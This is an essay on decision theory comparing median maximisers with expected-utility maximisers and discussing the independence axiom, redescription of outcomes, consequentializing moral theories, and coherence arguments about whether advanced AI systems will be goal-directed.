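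| Choices of the same kind of rule | Quantile | Expected utility | Neither often enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 8 | 19 people | 29 people | 13 people |
| At least 7 of 8 | 10 people | 12 people | 39 people |

The top row is weak evidence, because half the rules on offer were quantile rules. Someone picking at random would have about a 36 per cent chance of choosing a quantile rule at least five times, so we would expect about 22 of the 61 people to do so even if everyone picked at random. The bottom row is more convincing, because ten people chose a quantile rule at least seven times, and random picking would produce only about two.

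The choices between lotteries don't separate the two models sharply, since their success rates differed by less than one percentage point on average. Expected utility was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested it with only one family of utility functions, and they acknowledge that a more flexible family might fit better. The results suggest that a substantial minority of people sometimes choose by a quantile, often one near the median. The largest prize was under 30 dollars and no outcome was a disaster, so we can't infer from the experiment whether the same people would turn down fire insurance.

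## What does it show that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility?

The fact that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility shows almost nothing on its own, because every agent can be described this way. An agent that walks in circles or burns its money also maximises the expectation of some function of its history. We learn something from a utility function only if it predicts choices of the agent that we didn't use to fit it.

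### What each kind of utility function predicts

Suppose an agent chooses A (10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0) over B (5 for certain), and we fit a utility function to that choice. We then replace each option with a 0.6 chance of that option and a 0.4 chance of 0, and try to predict which the agent will choose.

| The utility function covers | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Policies | None, because the mixtures are new policies and can have any values |
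| Histories | None, because the mixtures add a chance event, so the histories are new |
| Outcomes, fitted afresh to each menu | None, because we wait for the choice before fitting the function |
| Outcomes, the same for every menu | The agent will choose A's mixture |

A median maximiser chooses B's mixture, so the only prediction in the table is false, though we can at least test it.

A utility function over policies does rule out some patterns of choice. If the agent chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and an agent that is never indifferent could choose between them in about 35 trillion ways, of which only about 3.6 million are consistent with a ranking. But the agent's choices among the ten don't determine where it would rank an eleventh, even if the eleventh is a mixture of two of them.

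The function that gives each policy its median is only an apparent exception. If we know that an agent ranks lotteries by their medians and prefers more money to less, we can predict its strict preferences in every problem without fitting any numbers. These predictions come from the formula for the median, and calling the result a utility adds nothing to them.

We need to know the whole policy to write down Shah's utility function over histories, so we have nothing left to predict in that problem. If the policy covers 20 situations with two options each, specifying the function takes 20 yes-or-no answers, as many as specifying the policy. A function over histories can carry over to a problem with the same histories and different odds. But if the second problem uses a blue die instead of a red one and the histories record the colour, the first function doesn't constrain any of the utilities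 in the second problem.

A fixed utility function over the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 is much more economical. With u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1, the only unknown is u(5). Suppose the agent takes a 0.6 chance of 10 over a sure 5, and a sure 5 over a 0.4 chance of 10. Then u(5) is between 0.4 and 0.6, and we can predict choices the agent has never faced:

- It will take a 0.9 chance of 5, worth at least 0.36, over a 0.3 chance of 10.
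- It will take a 0.4 chance of 10 over a 0.6 chance of 5, which is worth at most 0.36.

A median maximiser makes both of the choices we started from and fits the first prediction, but not the second.

These predictions depend on the independence axiom. Suppose we mix A and B separately with a sure 0, and ask an agent to choose between the two mixtures at each of ten weights on A and B, from 0.1 to 1. An agent that is never indifferent could answer in 1,024 ways, but a fixed utility function allows only two of them, always A or always B, so we can predict the other nine answers from any one.

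As with the *choices13k* data, even with a fixed utility function we can't infer anything about outcomes we haven't measured unless we assume something about the function's shape, such as that more money is better.

### The treat, won by a fair toss

The test also helps when someone makes a preference fit expected utility by describing the outcomes in more detail. If the outcomes specify only who gets the treat, no utility function can rank the mother's coin toss above giving it to either child outright. But if we distinguish "the treat, won by a fair toss" from "the treat, given outright", and assign them utilities of 1 and 0.8, whichever child gets it, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and ranks first.

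This description passes the test. If the utility is 0 when nobody gets the treat, the description implies that the mother prefers a 0.9 chance of holding the toss to giving the treat outright, and prefers giving it outright to a 0.7 chance of holding the toss. If she refused either trade, we would know that the numbers were wrong.

However, we can't measure everything in the refined description. To find the utility of 49 coins in the first section, we compared 49 for certain with gambles. "Abigail gets the treat, won by a fair toss" can't happen for certain, because any option that might lead to it must give Benjamin the same chance of winning. From the mother's choices we can work out the average utility of the two children's wins, but not each one separately. Yet the axioms require her to have preferences about a sure win for Abigail in a fair toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy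 lists two worries about refining outcomes. It credits this one to the philosopher John Broome and the other, that the axioms become trivial, to James Dreier.

A median maximiser illustrates the second worry. Suppose each outcome's description includes the median of the lottery it came from, and its utility equals that median. "10, from a lottery with a median of 10" and "0, from a lottery with a median of 10" then both have a utility of 10. A has an expected utility of 10, B has 5, A's mixture has 0 and B's mixture has 5. The median maximiser now maximises expected utility on every menu, and it no longer violates independence, because A's mixture contains none of A's outcomes.

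But this utility function also implies that the agent would rather leave A with nothing than leave B with 5 coins. A median maximiser that prefers more money to less has no such preference, whereas the mother does care whether the toss was fair.

### Which differences between outcomes count?

Philosophers have debated this question mainly in connection with transitivity. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences are circular, but he has a sensible explanation for them. If we treat "home, having turned down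 the mountains" as a separate outcome, his preferences are no longer circular.

But we can do this for anyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we count "Fiat, when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat, when the alternative was Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. Redescribing outcomes in this way makes any circular preferences transitive.

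Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but require the agent to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Cowardice could justify Maurice's distinction, and fairness could justify the mother's. The median of a lottery that has already been played seems a much weaker reason to distinguish outcomes.

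Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses this to argue that the moderate Humean view of rationality is unstable. On that view, no preference is irrational on its own, but some combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, every combination is acceptable. His limits on redescription prevent this, but they make some preferences irrational on their own, such as preferring one of two outcomes that don't differ in any way that matters.

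In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by relying on the agent's own attitudes. If Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and Rome to the mountains, transitivity requires him to prefer staying home without cowardice to going to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because choosing home over the mountains makes him a coward, but he can imagine it. He passes Dreier's test if he has the preferences about such imaginary choices that the new description requires. The mother passes if she prefers a child winning the treat in a fair toss to giving that child the treat outright. Our median maximiser fails, because it doesn't prefer getting 0 from A to getting 5 from B.

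Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the case of Mauricette. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the option that changes is Rome, because visiting it makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer home to the mountains under any description, so she fails the test designed for Maurice, although her explanation is as good as his. Dreier could reply that we should split Rome rather than home. Mamou accepts that a test covering every possible split might work, but thinks it would demand a great deal of an agent who is only choosing a holiday.

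Filipović's objection seems more serious. Herb could also have all the required imaginary preferences. For example, he might sincerely prefer a Fiat share offered next to a Renault share over a Volkswagen share. He would then count as rational by Dreier's test, and so would anyone else with suitable imaginary preferences.

The philosopher Philip Pettit held that people care about an option only because of the properties it would have, such as being fair or disappointing one's mother. Outcomes are then the same if they share all the properties the agent cares about. As Mamou reports, Pettit concluded that decision theory can't stand alone, because it needs ordinary psychology to identify those properties. Mamou agrees that something is missing, but would add a separate theory of how to represent decision problems instead of psychology. On his account, the description of a problem in standard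 decision theory already includes everything that matters to the agent, and the axioms are not designed to test whether it does.

Filipović argues that every solution of this kind faces a dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes are different, almost any pattern of preferences becomes rational, because the same interests are used to distinguish the outcomes and to rank them. If something else determines it, we need a theory of which interests are legitimate, and rationality then requires more than consistency. He proposes keeping the original descriptions of the outcomes and accepting that axioms such as transitivity hold only in some areas of life.

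The dilemma matters less for prediction than for rationality. To predict choices, we only have to fix the description before we look at those choices. If Herb kept the same feelings about the same pairings, we could predict his choices reliably, but that would give us no reason to think him sensible.

### Changing the rule instead of the outcomes

The same approach works for Allais's choices as for the mother's. Someone who turns down a sure 1 million for option Q, and then draws the one ball that pays nothing, might feel that "0, having given up a sure million" is worse than an ordinary 0. If 1 million has a utility of 1, 5 million has 1.2 and an ordinary 0 has 0, both common choices maximise expected utility as long as the regretful 0 has a utility below −1. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson developed a general theory in which utility may depend on what would have happened otherwise.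 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theory also accommodates preferences about fairness.

Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes simple and changes the rule. In her view, some people care about how the results of a gamble are spread, even if they don't care about anything further in the results themselves. She therefore adds a *risk function* r, which rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If we list the outcomes from worst to best and write pᵢ for the chance of getting at least xᵢ, the value of a lottery is

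u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome, since the agent is sure to do at least that well. We then add each improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. With u(x) = x, the cautious agent values A at 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, so it prefers B.

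The median is an extreme case of the same formula, in which r is 1 for probabilities of one half or more and 0 for smaller ones. Each improvement then counts fully if the agent has at least an even chance of getting it, and otherwise not at all, so the total equals the median. A scores 10 and B scores 5, while A's mixture scores 0 and B's mixture scores 5.

Describing a median maximiser by r and u seems better than describing it by any expected utility over refined outcomes. The same r and u apply to every menu and predict new choices, and we don't have to say that the agent loves losing in lotteries with high medians. The description also makes clear that the agent violates the independence axiom.

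### Restating moral theories as maximising the good

Moral philosophers have a similar debate. A consequentialist holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that this rule gives the same verdicts as the rival. Portmore's method, in *Consequentializing moral theories*, is to take whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the rival theory and make it relevant to the ranking of outcomes. For example, if breaking promises is wrong under the rival theory, an outcome that contains a broken promise ranks lower. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory, and *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* discusses a similar claim by Dreier.

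The method runs into trouble with one common belief about promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Suppose the same is true of everyone, and that outcomes record only who broke a promise. We can then derive four rankings:

- Abe should keep his promise even if Bert and Carl then break theirs, so "Bert and Carl" ranks above "Abe".
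- If Abe has broken his promise, Carl should still keep his, so "Abe" ranks above "Abe and Carl".
- Bert should keep his promise even if Abe and Carl then break theirs, so "Abe and Carl" ranks above "Bert".
- If Bert has broken his promise, Carl should still keep his, so "Bert" ranks above "Bert and Carl".

The rankings form a circle, so no single ranking fits them all. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking, in which that person's own broken promises count for more. This resembles giving a median maximiser a separate utility function for each menu. We get the right verdicts but give up the idea that there is one thing to maximise.

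Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, uses this kind of reasoning to show that consequentialism isn't empty. He defines it as broadly as he can, but still requires a single good that everyone ought to maximise. This excludes theories on which right and wrong depend on who is acting, as well as theories that allow genuine moral dilemmas. If someone has promised to be in two places at once, for example, a theory that allows dilemmas might hold that every available act is wrong. A consequentialist has to permit at least one act, because among finitely many outcomes one is always at least as good as the others.

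Brown also asks whether a restated theory is still the same theory. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and they build a blue copy next door, your house is still red. He suggests that a consequentialist can avoid this problem by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised, just as chemists once defined phlogiston as whatever burning bodies give off. Vaniver's definition of utility as the thing whose expected value you maximise works in the same way. With such a definition, a theory that fits really is a form of consequentialism, but we can't cite the goodness of the outcome as an independent reason for acting.

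Two theories can also give the same verdicts for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person might hold that we should maximise pleasure because God wills it, and another because it has the best outcome. Similarly, a median maximiser and an agent with a step utility at 10 both choose A over B, but the second would keep its threshold at 10 if the options changed.

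### Coherence and goal-directed agents

In AI safety, the dispute is about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. According to one argument, a capable system would avoid choices that needlessly sacrifice things it values, so it would satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility. It would therefore steer the world towards whatever it valued. Shah objected to the last step, because a system can have a utility function without having goals in any ordinary sense.

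Critics of Shah replied that the utility functions that matter depend on the state of the world and not on the agent's actions, and that his construction doesn't work for those. Shah answered that we first need a reason to think an AI system would care about states of the world, which is what his construction was meant to show. He thought there were such reasons, for example that people will want systems that pursue goals and will build them.

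Both sides can be right. Once we restrict what the utility function may depend on, describing an agent as maximising expected utility rules out some behaviour, but the axioms alone don't determine which restriction to use.

### What utilities over final states rule out

A simple theorem shows that if utility depends only on the final state and each action has one certain result, some policies are optimal only when all final states are equally good. Suppose an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, can reach every state from every other, and has the policy of always staying where it is. When it starts in X, it stays there although it could have gone to Y, so the policy is optimal only if X is at least as good as Y. When it starts in Y, the same reasoning requires Y to be at least as good as X. X and Y must therefore be equally good, and the same holds for every pair of states.

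The general proof works backwards from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose that at some step the policy goes to P from one state and to Q from another, although both were available each time. If the policy is optimal, P and Q must have the same value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such ties connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility function. Otherwise, we can rank the groups of tied states, and the policy is optimal for a utility function that isn't constant.

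An agent that makes one move among three states has 27 possible policies, because it can go to any of the three from each. Some non-constant utility function fits each of the 21 policies that leave at least one state unreached. No such function fits the other six, which are staying put, the two ways of going round in a circle, and the three ways of swapping two states while staying in the third. If the policy must also be the only best one, three remain, each of which sends the agent to a single state wherever it starts.

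The result depends on putting all the value at the end. If we can also reward earlier steps, we can reward whatever a policy does, so every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. The theorem therefore concerns agents that act now to influence something later. It doesn't need traders or money pumps, and it holds approximately for approximately optimal agents. If the agent always gets within a small amount of the best value, the values of the tied states can differ only slightly.

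But the theorem doesn't distinguish a median maximiser from any other agent with a ranking of final states. Without chance, every policy leads to one certain outcome, and the median of a certain outcome is that outcome, so a median maximiser always meets the theorem's conditions. Independence constrains choices only when there are probabilities, and the theorem has none. Its proof also fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, because values can then no longer be assigned to earlier states in the same way.

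### Appointing a successor

Another argument does involve chance. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* considers a leader who has to appoint a successor before anyone knows which of several problems the successor will face. It imposes two conditions. The first, which the post calls consequentialism, is that the leader's behaviour must depend only on the list of lotteries on offer. The second, reflective stability, is that if some candidate would do what the leader would do in each problem, the leader's decision must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

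A median maximiser fails it. Suppose the successor will face the die-roll tree, in which it chooses between A and B with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets 0. If the leader faced only the choice between A and B, it would take A. But taking B in the tree gives the better overall median, so the leader appoints a successor who will take B, unlike the leader itself.

The first step of the proof rules out this pattern in general. In the triangle of lotteries, the agent turns down a move from A towards B when it chooses A over B, and a move in the opposite direction when it chooses B's mixture over A's. The post shows that if an agent turns down opposite moves, we can construct two appointments that offer the same overall lotteries but in which stability requires different decisions. An agent whose behaviour depends only on the lotteries can't meet both requirements.

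It follows that all the moves a stable agent turns down lie on one side of a line, or of a flat surface if there are more than three outcomes. The direction perpendicular to that line or surface gives the utilities, much as in the rubber-band construction. If two lotteries tie, a second direction breaks the tie, then a third if necessary, so lexicographic rankings count as expected-utility maximisation in the post. The utility function cannot be constant here, because there is always some direction in which the agent's choice is best.

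The mother fails the condition too, if outcomes record only who gets the treat. Suppose there is an even chance that a neighbour will give Abigail the treat, and otherwise the mother's successor will decide. The mother herself would toss a coin, which would give Abigail an overall chance of 0.75. She would rather appoint someone who would give the treat to Benjamin, so that each child has an equal chance. That appointment seems reasonable, so it is hard to see why she should have to appoint someone like herself.

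The resolute median maximiser escapes the theorem in a different way, because its choice between A and B depends on its larger plan as well as on the lotteries in front of it. The disagreement about Hammond's theorem therefore applies here too. The post's author hopes that a similar result holds for thought, because choosing a plan before an observation arrives is like choosing who will act on it, but lists several ways the comparison fails.

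Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems in the usual sense. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't prove that an agent without a utility function will choose a policy that is worse than another by its own preferences. Proving that requires a further argument about how the agent behaves over time. The resolute median maximiser supports his view in the case of the independence axiom, because it violates the axiom but, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, never follows a dominated policy.

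Thornley's main concern was completeness. An agent might have no preference between X and Y without regarding them as exactly equally good. Such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent that always stays put could have preferences like this. Only a constant utility function over final states fits its policy, but if it has no preferences between the states, it loses nothing by staying where it is.

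### Does the equivalence make the median rule rational?

Showing that the best-median policy maximises some expected utility does not show that it is rational to follow it, because every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. For example, the sophisticated median maximiser paid 1 to end up with less in every case, and we can write down a function over histories for which that was the best thing to do.

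The argument is slightly better if the utility function is defined only over outcomes, because then not every policy can be described as maximising expected utility. The step utility at 10 shows that choosing A over B is consistent with the axioms, so an agent who made only that choice would have done nothing wrong. But the axioms concern an agent's preferences between all lotteries, and the median maximiser stops maximising the expected value of this utility function when the menu changes.

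The matching utility function can even count against the choice. The median maximiser that refuses fire insurance acts like an agent whose utility function is a step at 300,000. For that agent, paying 100 for insurance is as bad as losing the house, and few people would want to adopt such a function.

### Does the equivalence make independence empty?

Independence rules out some combinations of choices, even though every policy fits some utility function. It constrains choices across different menus, so no single choice between two lotteries violates it. Transitivity likewise doesn't forbid any single choice between two options.

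The median maximiser's two choices conflict with independence if the outcomes are held fixed. We can remove the conflict by including the history, the menu or the median in the outcomes, but this changes what the axiom applies to. Independence stops constraining choices only if we can redescribe the outcomes without limit after seeing the choices.

Anyone who allows that must say the same about transitivity, as Herb's shares show. This would be awkward for a defender of the median, because one of the rule's attractions is that it ranks all lotteries consistently by a single number. Houshalter instead fixed the outcomes in advance, as numbers of lives saved, which made it possible for preferences to violate independence, and he explicitly rejected that axiom.
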